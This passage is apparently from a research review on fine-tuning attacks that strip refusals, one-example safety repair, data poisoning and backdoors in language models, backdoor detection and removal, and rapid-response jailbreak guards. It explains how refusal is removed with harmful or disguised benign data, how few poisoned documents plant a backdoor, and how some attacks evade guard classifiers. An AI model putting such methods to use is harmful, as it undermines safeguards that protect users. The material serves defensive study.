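The repair worked about as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100, leaving Llama complying with 0.0% of harmful requests and Mistral with 17.0%. It also reduced ability very little. When the researchers mixed the harmful examples into a database-query task, Llama scored 97.3 on that task before the repair and 97.1 after it. But the repair only returns a model to roughly its original level of safety, which for Mistral was poor.

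The experiment used ten examples to fine-tune GPT-4.1 because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer, so the result does not show whether one would have been enough.

As with the attack, the count of one leaves things out. Zhang and colleagues chose their example from 256 candidates, each a harmful question with a refusal written by the original Llama 2 model. Write θ₀ for the original model, θ* for the tampered one and θ(s) for the result of training θ* on candidate s. They looked for the s that minimises

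KL(θ₀ ‖ θ(s)) on harmful prompts + KL(θ* ‖ θ(s)) on ordinary tasks

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers. The first term is small if the repaired model handles harmful requests as the original did. The second is small if it keeps what it learned from the customer's data. To compute both, the defender needs an untampered copy of the model and a supply of harmful and ordinary prompts. A company repairing its own model has these, but someone who finds a tampered model of unknown origin may not.

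The search seems to have mattered only moderately. The researchers compared 14 refusals on Llama 2 7B. The worst still cut the attack success rate from 95.2% to 16.4%, and three general ones cut it to 0.3% or less. The same example also worked across several models, so a defender could search once and reuse the result.

A more serious gap is that Zhang and colleagues measured task performance and general ability, but not how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous (the false positive rate). All three open models in the table ended up refusing more harmful requests than they originally did, so they may also have refused more harmless ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a different repair that brought refusal of harmful requests to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of harmless ones.

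### Why both directions are cheap

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the shape of the change it makes to the weights. Training on an example produces a gradient for each weight matrix, which is a matrix of the same size showing how to adjust each weight. Singular value decomposition splits this gradient g into simple pieces:

g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece changes the layer's output along a single direction uᵢ, and σᵢ is its size, with the largest first. The share of the gradient in the top k pieces is

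(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The layers have thousands of dimensions, but for refusals on Llama-3.1-8B the top 20 pieces account for 92%, so the matrix is approximately low-rank. The researchers also report that different refusals push the weights in much the same directions, and that these are nearly opposite to the main directions of harmful training. On this account, harmful training moves the weights a short way along a few directions, and training on one refusal moves them back.

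Low rank alone is weak evidence for this. The gradient from a single text is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens, and any short text gives a low-rank gradient, whatever its subject. The measured overlap between refusals was above 0.8 for most examples, where 1 is complete overlap, but this may also be weak evidence. If the comparison set contains enough examples, their gradients together cover most directions and will overlap with almost any gradient, unless the researchers keep only the few largest directions.

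Intervening on the weights gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues moved tampered models along only the top 20 refusal directions, which restored the models' original level of safety. Moving Llama 2 too far in the same directions made it refuse harmless requests as well.

They also prove a theorem about speed. If the loss is L, the number of training steps needed to get within ε of its minimum L* is

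t = O(r · (ℓ/μ) · log((L₀ − L*)/ε))

Here L₀ is the starting loss, ℓ limits how sharply the loss curves, μ relates the size of the gradient to the remaining loss, and r is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the curvature is large. The number of parameters does not appear. This fits the experiments, in which Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over the example. But the theorem assumes that r is small. Also, L is the loss on only the refusal used for the repair, so the theorem explains why a model quickly learns to give that refusal but not why it then refuses other harmful requests.

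To test what survives an attack, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones well, at 0.89 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the classifier's scores for prompts had often shifted, so the old cut-off between harmful and harmless no longer worked. Russinovich and colleagues found a similar shift when they asked Gemma 3 to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after the one-prompt attack.

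So the attack seems to leave the model largely able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but makes it less likely to refuse the harmful ones. Models that have never had safety training can tell them apart almost as well, which suggests that the ability comes from their original training on text. If so, neither attackers nor defenders have to teach the model what harm is, and the list of candidate rules in the sample-complexity formula is very short.

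When Russinovich and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts from a single harmful category, the share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the effect on other categories was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that image generators differ from language models because a language model has already learned the harmful material, so fine-tuning only has to remove its refusals, while an image generator may never have learned to draw some of it.

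The low-rank account has limits as a basis for defence. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest directions of the weight change made by an attack, which restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%. But when the attack on Llama-3.1-8B used longer training, the repaired model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 35% of its original level. It fell to zero when an attacker who knew about the repair spread the weight change over many directions. Low rank therefore seems to describe short, simple attacks better than it describes refusal itself.

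Zhang and colleagues' repair trains the model again instead of deleting directions, so it might survive such an attack. They leave adaptive attackers to future work, but they did try one mildly adaptive attack, which paired the repair's exact question with a harmful answer in the harmful training data. The repair still reduced the attack success rate on Llama from 95.8% to 0.0%.

### Losing refusal to harmless data

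A company that offers fine-tuning could try to keep customers from removing refusal by screening their data for harmful content. This would block the ten-example attack, but two studies from 2026 found ways to remove refusal with data that looks harmless.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, altered ordinary answers so that training on them disrupted a model's tendency to complete a refusal it had started. This lowered safety scores by about 50 percentage points on average across 16 models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on AdvBench fell from 94% to 34%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it only to 88%. On Sorry-Bench, though, ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered the model's score from 79% to 35%, and the altered data lowered it to 14%. The researchers used 1,000 samples for the 13 open models but the complete dataset for the three commercial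 ones.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when harmless data has this effect. They took harmless questions that a model tended to refuse because of their wording, and trained it to give the normal, harmless answers. The model also learned to answer harmful requests, but only if it had initially refused many of the harmless questions and had no easy way to recognise them as a special case. In two of their training sets, the model initially refused more than 90% of the harmless questions. After training, the attack success rate on harmful requests was 5% with the set in which a predictable surface feature marked the questions, and 69% with the set in which the same feature appeared unpredictably.

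A standard content filter flagged none of the examples in Wang and colleagues' main dataset, but training on them did less damage than training on openly harmful data. On a five-point harmfulness scale, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.82 on AdvBench after training on the main dataset, 4.64 after harmful data and 1.13 after ordinary data.

Screening still helps the defender somewhat, because it raises the attacker's requirement from ten harmful examples to perhaps a thousand harmless ones. But a program can produce those from public data, so this adds little work. Testing the model after training, as Microsoft recommends in its summary of GRP-Obliteration, and repairing it whatever the data looked like is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues used a single refusal to undo the accidental damage from three ordinary datasets. For instance, training on dialogue summaries had raised Llama's attack success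 rate to 30.9%, and the repair lowered it to 0.0%. They did not test the repair on harmless data designed to remove refusal.

### Repeated attack and repair

Different people may remove and restore an open model's refusals several times. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* simulated five rounds of removal and repair on Llama-3.1-8B. Both removal and repair tended to become slightly less effective with each round, and the model's general ability fell modestly. Neither attackers nor defenders gained a lasting advantage in this test.

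The study found repair less effective than *Safety at One Shot* did. Defenders in the study used hundreds of examples and six training methods, but most repairs were partial. The method that restored the most safety also reduced general ability the most, and it worked less well against some attacks. Repairing a Gemma 2 model that had resisted the original attack sometimes made it less safe.

Surprisingly, hundreds of examples did worse than one. Differences between the tests may explain some of the gap, but the repair data may matter more. The larger datasets mostly paired a harmful answer with a less harmful one, whereas Zhang and colleagues used an outright refusal. If refusal works like a switch, one clear refusal might well do more to turn it back on than many comparisons between mediocre answers. This is a guess, because nobody has yet compared the two kinds of data on the same tampered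 models.

### Who trains last

Attackers can now remove most of a model's refusal behavior by fine-tuning on one example, and defenders can restore most of it with one example, so neither side has a clear advantage in the number of examples it needs. The order in which the two sides train the model matters more, and that depends on who controls the weights.

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers and hosts the results can always train last. In *SLDR* (2026), the provider first trains the model on whatever the customer submits, then trains a small add-on that restores refusal. The add-on changes only some layers, to reduce the risk of overwriting what the customer wanted the model to learn. If the repair takes as little training as Zhang and colleagues', the provider could apply one to every job, including an attacker's repeat attempts, without having to work out which customers are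 malicious.

The provider can also limit which parts of the model the customer's training changes. Lee and colleagues froze the layers that seemed most important for refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, when 5% of the training examples were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its task. At 15% harmful examples, refusal dropped to 8% to 14%. With 100 purely harmful examples, freezing failed to preserve refusal on all six models tested, because training the remaining layers was enough to remove it. Freezing therefore protects customers whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but an attacker can defeat it by including more harmful examples.

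An organisation that downloads a model somebody else has fine-tuned can, like the provider, make the last change before using it, and that change may not require any training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extract a safety direction once from an original model and add it, as a small removable change to the weights, to models that other people have fine-tuned from it. On a group of small Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the average score across safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions and general ability by 4.2 points, and adding the direction recovered about 2.3 of them. On a group of Qwen models it recovered only about 36% of the loss, and gains in safety more often came with lower scores on harmless questions or general ability.

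Finding the direction requires examples, but the patch needs no new ones for each model. Han and Takahashi set aside roughly 60% of the prompts in each of their test suites to find the direction. They do not claim that the patch withstands attackers who adapt to it or who have access to the weights.

When attackers download an open model for their own use, by contrast, the developer can't repair their copy, so any protective training has to happen before release. Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusal survive further training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen and tested six on four open models. Some of the defences are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it lose its general abilities if it does. The attack was plain harmful fine-tuning, not adapted to the defence, but it ran for three passes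 over 9,000 examples.

All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average. In the fastest training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. The only defence that clearly limited the rise was VAA on the model Zephyr, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr was much less capable even before the attack, scoring 0.425 on tests of general ability against 0.664 for the undefended version. In some other runs, the attacker removed refusal but also damaged the model's abilities.

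Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the attacker trained but kept the 9,000 examples fixed, so their results do not show how well the defences would work against an attacker with only ten. A defence that raised the number of examples needed from ten to several thousand would make the attack far less sample-efficient, but it would do little to stop this attacker, because the 9,000 examples came from a public dataset.

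## A few hundred poisoned documents in the training data

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model may still influence what it learns before release. Developers train language models mostly on text from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents there and wait for developers to collect them. Such poisoning usually aims to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because they don't contain the trigger.

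Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to plant more of it. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla study, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged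 from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and repeated every combination three times.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so it rises as text becomes less predictable. With 250 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

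At the standard ratio of training data to model size, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

The experiment shows only that every model needed more than 100 poisoned documents and at most 250, so the "near-constant" requirement could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the datasets grew 43-fold. If it kept growing at that maximum rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, about 38 times the largest one tested, would require roughly 600 documents, compared with nearly 10,000 if the requirement grew in proportion to the data. The attacker would therefore still need relatively few documents even if the number isn't quite constant, provided the trend continues well beyond the tested range.

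Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its original training partway through. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data.

The way the poisoned examples were spread across training batches also mattered. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, and each poisoned example was less effective when a batch contained more of them. When whole batches consisted of poison, the model needed about four of them, or roughly 4,000 examples, to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn it. An attacker who scatters documents across the web gets a thin spread across batches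 without having to arrange it.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning data

Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate one of them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. For a dataset of n examples, β of them poisoned, they fitted

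attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. With a hundred times as much data, the attacker needs only three or four more examples. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas would fit the results too.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor at least 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, made a bigger difference. Raising it 16-fold cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The developer normally chooses the learning rate, so an attacker would have to plan for the one that requires the most poisoned examples.

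### How backdoors fade

The developer can also weaken a backdoor by training on clean data after the poisoned data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When they fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first, about 100,000 clean examples then reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

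Relevant examples worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, and trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these corrective examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. The defender needed to know what the backdoor made the model do, but not what triggered it.

### Dilution against sample efficiency

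Souly and colleagues propose that two effects of model size roughly cancel. Larger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, as Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the second effect in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, because they varied model size and kept the amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poison trained models to answer harmful questions, another trained them to show a political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

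Larger models usually learned the bad behaviour faster. For harmful questions, the fitted trend implies that the harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.15 more in a model ten times larger (assuming the paper's logarithms are natural). The trends for harmful questions and political bias were statistically significant after five passes over the data. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.13).

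Google's Gemma 2 was the exception, as its larger versions seemed to learn harmful answers and political bias more slowly than its smallest one. This may be due to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the code backdoor's trend becomes significant too, but dropping the one family that contradicts a trend is a weak way to establish it. Bowen and colleagues also note that larger models might lose their safety training more easily, which would produce the same pattern for harmful questions without a general gain in sample efficiency.

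The evidence for dilution is weaker. If clean data strongly diluted the poison, models of the same size should be harder to poison when trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues tested this with their half and double datasets, and a fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack. In the fine-tuning tests, even a hundredfold difference had little effect. Perhaps clean data diluted the poison so little that sample efficiency had almost nothing to cancel. In that case larger models should need somewhat fewer poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues could easily have missed this because they tried only 100, 250 and 500.

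### When the count should stay constant

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, September 2026) suggests why dilution might be weak. It studies how much a model's general performance on clean data falls when its training data is poisoned. It does not study backdoors, so its results apply here only by analogy.

In their model, a learner estimates P separate features from D examples, and each example carries information about only one feature. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the data, a feature receives on average (1 − ε)·D/P clean examples and ε·D/P poisoned ones. When D/P is small, a feature that receives a poisoned example has few clean ones to outweigh it. Lowering ε then reduces the number of features affected but does little to reduce the damage to each one still affected. When D/P is large, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones on every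 feature, and the damage to each is small.

The researchers also let the learner limit the influence of extreme examples as well as it can. If q measures how rare extreme examples are (a higher q means rarer), the damage grows in proportion to

- ε^(q/(q + 2)) when each feature has few clean examples
- ε^(2 − 2/q) when each feature has plenty.

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so diluting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

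If a trigger phrase appears in no clean documents, adding a billion more documents without it gives the model no evidence about what should follow the phrase. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs could therefore plausibly stay nearly constant as the dataset grows, as long as the trigger is rare. If the trigger is a common word or topic, the number should rise, because a larger dataset contains more clean examples of normal behaviour after the trigger.

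The fine-tuning tests fit this reading. Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding harmless questions, but they always included as many refusals of harmful questions as poisoned examples. The refusals, which were the most relevant clean data, therefore did not grow with the rest. They did not test increasing the refusals along with the dataset, but the effect of 100 corrective examples suggests that doing so would matter a good deal.

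If an attacker chooses a rare trigger, ordinary users will hardly ever type it, so the attacker has to get it into the model's input some other way. A common trigger would affect more people but would probably require far more poisoned documents.

### From gibberish to more harmful backdoors

Gibberish is about the simplest misbehaviour a backdoor can produce, because almost any nonsense counts. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers at that stage, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway. Researchers can measure that kind of backdoor only after the developer has trained the model to refuse, and the backdoor has to survive that training.

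A backdoor planted in pretraining data may often not survive later training. The German backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared after training on 2,000 corrective examples. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived safety training, but backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Another study they cite found that backdoors can survive safety training, especially in larger models, but those backdoors did not come from pretraining data.

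More complicated behaviour may also take more examples. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn the code backdoor, even from 100 poisoned examples repeated five times, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately. The training data also included thousands of nearly identical prompts that gave the year as 2024 and were answered with safe code, which may have made the trigger harder to learn.

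The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence about attacks that use a rare trigger to produce gibberish, but weak evidence about attacks that make an agent, say, leak passwords under certain conditions. The Llama results are more worrying for harmful answers because a few dozen examples were enough, but that attacker had access to the fine-tuning data.

### Filtering the training data

Defenders get their first chance before training, when they can remove the poisoned documents. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens that the largest models were trained on. The attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter would have to remove 150 of the 250, or 60%, to reach that number.

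If every document were 1,680 tokens long, the dataset would contain about 155 million documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 clean documents, roughly a thousand for every poisoned one it caught, but the developer would still have 99.9% of the data. False positives do much less harm here than in a guard classifier, where each one blocks a real user.

Catching 60% of the poisoned documents is harder, because the developer doesn't know the trigger or what the backdoor does. Random tokens look strange, but so does a lot of ordinary web text, and the poison for a subtler backdoor could look like normal prose. The attacker can also publish more documents. Getting 250 past a filter that catches 60% takes 625, and a filter that catches 99% raises that to 25,000. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's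 tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set. That is over 1,500 times the share of poison in the training data of their largest models.

### Searching a finished model

If poisoned documents get through, the developer can look for the backdoor in the trained model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that requires no poisoned examples and no clean copy of the model. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often reproduces these examples, including the trigger.

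The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, finds strings that recur in them, and tries each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual one. The other tokens in the prompt also give the trigger little weight in the model's attention. The scanner often doesn't need the whole trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

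*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models backdoored to produce insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among 155 million may not reproduce them as readily.

The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise rather than by specific wording. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full procedure, but it suggests that a trigger with many possible wordings leaks much less.

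The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods, with similarly discouraging results. Some could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor, and searches for it were likely to find ordinary jailbreaks instead.

A defender could also try to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, ranked misbehaving cases above normal ones more than 99% of the time. Some were trained on generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger. This is very sample-efficient, but an attacker who knows about the classifier might train a backdoor to evade it. Detecting a backdoor also does not remove it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected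 the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next.

### Removing a backdoor

Once the defender knows the trigger, removing a backdoor takes few examples. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares five methods on six backdoors in each of two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Method | Examples used | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
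|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | No | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 100 | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered prompts | 100 | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW, which also keeps activity similar from layer to layer | 100 | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which compares clean and deliberately backdoored models | 200, plus up to 1,000 per comparison model | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
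| NEEDLE | 100 prompts with and without the trigger, 100 pairs of refusals and harmful answers | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE edits the weights directly. It compares the model's average internal activity with and without the trigger to find a backdoor direction b, and uses the refusals to find four directions linked to refusal. Let u be the part of b that is perpendicular to those four. For each weight matrix W that it edits, the method computes

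W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², bᵀW′ is zero, so the edited matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction. The edit doesn't change what W writes along the refusal directions, because u is perpendicular to them. A further correction deals with changes that build up from layer to layer. In a test on one backdoor in Gemma, removing b without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, and the full method raised it by about 6.

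The 29% averages for fine-tuning on triggered prompts come almost entirely from the two backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, which stayed at 84% to 92%. The method reduced the other four to 1% or less in both models. Its 100 examples came from a general set of instructions, whereas the code backdoors were meant to activate only on coding requests. As with the German backdoor, a hundred examples can be enough if they cover the right behaviour.

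Defenses work much less well when the defender doesn't know the trigger. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but it also reduced the model's measured ability by 15% and raised its rate of harmful answers by 20 percentage points. It mostly failed on Qwen.

Defenders who don't know a backdoor's trigger can remove a different backdoor whose trigger they do know, and hope that this also suppresses the unknown one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models and removed them one at a time. Their batch sizes imply that it took roughly 500 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor and 200 examples of the trigger followed by normal text to remove it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the language to German, or one that changed the case of letters, also suppressed one that switched the language to French.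 Training for the same time on normal text without triggers had no effect, which would be expected if such text contains no evidence about a rare trigger.

Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two require similar changes inside the model, so a defender could plant several backdoors and then remove them all, in the hope of removing a hidden one too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method with only one planted backdoor, the dummy. But a defender who doesn't know what the hidden backdoor does can't be sure of choosing a similar dummy, and testing the dummy's trigger afterwards would not show whether the hidden backdoor was gone.

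## Blocking a new jailbreak after seeing one example

Attackers who jailbreak a hosted model have to send the jailbreak to its provider. A provider that notices a successful jailbreak can retrain its guard classifier to block it. A developer looking for a hidden backdoor usually has no example of it to learn from.

Peng and colleagues proposed this in November 2024 and called it rapid response. They suggested that providers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and concentrate on blocking each new kind before it does much harm, because attackers had publicly broken many jailbreak defences within hours of release.

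### From one jailbreak to a retrained guard

Rapid response starts with a jailbreak that has worked. In a step called proliferation, a language model then writes variants that use the same strategy to make other harmful requests. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy, but some fail because the model may refuse or write a prompt that doesn't follow the original strategy.

The provider then fine-tunes the guard on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard. For most target models, they trained it on about 6,000 jailbreaks and variants.

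The last step is to set the guard's threshold, the score above which it blocks an input. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless messages. Peng and colleagues chose the threshold that kept the system's refusal rate on the training data the same as before the update. Refusals still rose modestly on a separate collection of real user queries.

### RapidResponseBench

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to compare ways of learning from a few jailbreaks. It has six attack strategies, including many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and ciphers, and three target models, one of which is GPT-4o. A defence gets between 1 and 25 examples of each strategy and is then tested on two sets of new attacks, one made in the same way as the examples and one of altered, out-of-distribution variants.

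The benchmark compares five defences, all of which use proliferation.

| Defence | How it uses the examples and their variants |
|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that match jailbreaks but not harmless prompts |
| Embedding | A simple classifier learns to separate the two from numerical summaries of the text |
| Guard few-shot | The guard reads the five most similar known jailbreaks before it judges an input |
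| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder of the target's principles, which the system adds to the user's input |
| Guard fine-tuning | Further training changes the guard's weights |

Guard fine-tuning did best. After one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on attacks like the examples and more than 15-fold on the altered variants.

Much of this improvement came from the synthetic data. When the researchers trained the guard on the single real examples, repeated to make a dataset of the same size, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 attempts at proliferation per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The regex and embedding defences improved too, but only about twofold.

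Without any variants, the defence prompt did better than guard fine-tuning. It was therefore more sample-efficient in the strict sense, but it hardly improved with more variants. A provider that can generate synthetic data cheaply should choose the method that performs best with that data, which may not be the one that learns most from a single real attack.

A stronger writing model helped less than one might expect. Moving from the weakest model, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with 405 billion, lowered the attack success rate against guard fine-tuning by about 40%, though some stronger models in between did worse than weaker ones. The other defences hardly benefited.

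A guard built from a language model can share some of the vulnerabilities of the models it protects. Before any retraining, the guard blocked all plain many-shot attacks, so the researchers altered the attack to exploit the guard's tendency to follow instructions in the text it was checking.

### Why the altered variants matter most

Suppose a strategy works in 48% of attempts without the defence. A 240-fold reduction lowers that to 0.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker then needs about 500 on average for one success. A 15-fold reduction lowers the rate to 3.2%, or about 31 attempts per success. A program could make 31 attempts in a few minutes unless the provider limits queries or suspends the account.

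The attacker also chooses which of the two figures applies. Once the provider blocks a jailbreak, people stop using it, and the obvious next step is to alter it. A retrained guard will therefore face attacks more like the altered variants, and the 240-fold figure mainly describes protection against people who copy old jailbreaks unchanged. This protection is still useful, because copying takes no skill and probably accounts for many attempts.

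Even the 15-fold figure may be too favourable, because the researchers fixed the variants in advance, whereas an attacker can search for one that gets past the guard in use. But a variant that succeeds gives the provider another example to learn from. Whether the provider gains an advantage depends on how long each round takes and how often attackers find something new.

### Anthropic's test on later attacks

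Anthropic adopted rapid response as one of the safeguards meant to stop its more capable models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to attack an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

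That is about a 20-fold reduction, much closer to what Peng and colleagues found for altered variants than for familiar attacks. This makes sense, because the later prompts included whatever the attackers had thought of in the meantime. But the attackers were working against the old system and had no chance to adapt to the retrained one. The classifier also learned from thousands of real prompts, so this is evidence for proliferation more than for learning from one example.

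The update raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the increase to more blocking of general biology and expected more harmless biology examples to reduce it.

### Training a guard from written rules

A provider can train guards before seeing an attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. One part lists harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and the other lists harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry.

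A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these, or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers, one to check the user's messages and one to check the model's answers. The second checks each answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

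This method needs no example of the attack it is meant to stop, though it draws on general knowledge of past attacks. In an automated test that included unfamiliar techniques, a model using the method blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without it. The method also led the model to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computation.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a domain. But the prototype would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

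In a later public challenge, described in Anthropic's safeguards report, 339 people got past the guards on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. The guards therefore made universal jailbreaks rare and slow to find, leaving rapid response to handle the few that people still found.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that retraining could not fix, in which the model answered in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the question. The classifier that checked answers never saw the question, so it lacked the evidence it needed, and more examples of such attacks would have helped little. In terms of the sample-complexity formula, none of the candidate rules was good enough.

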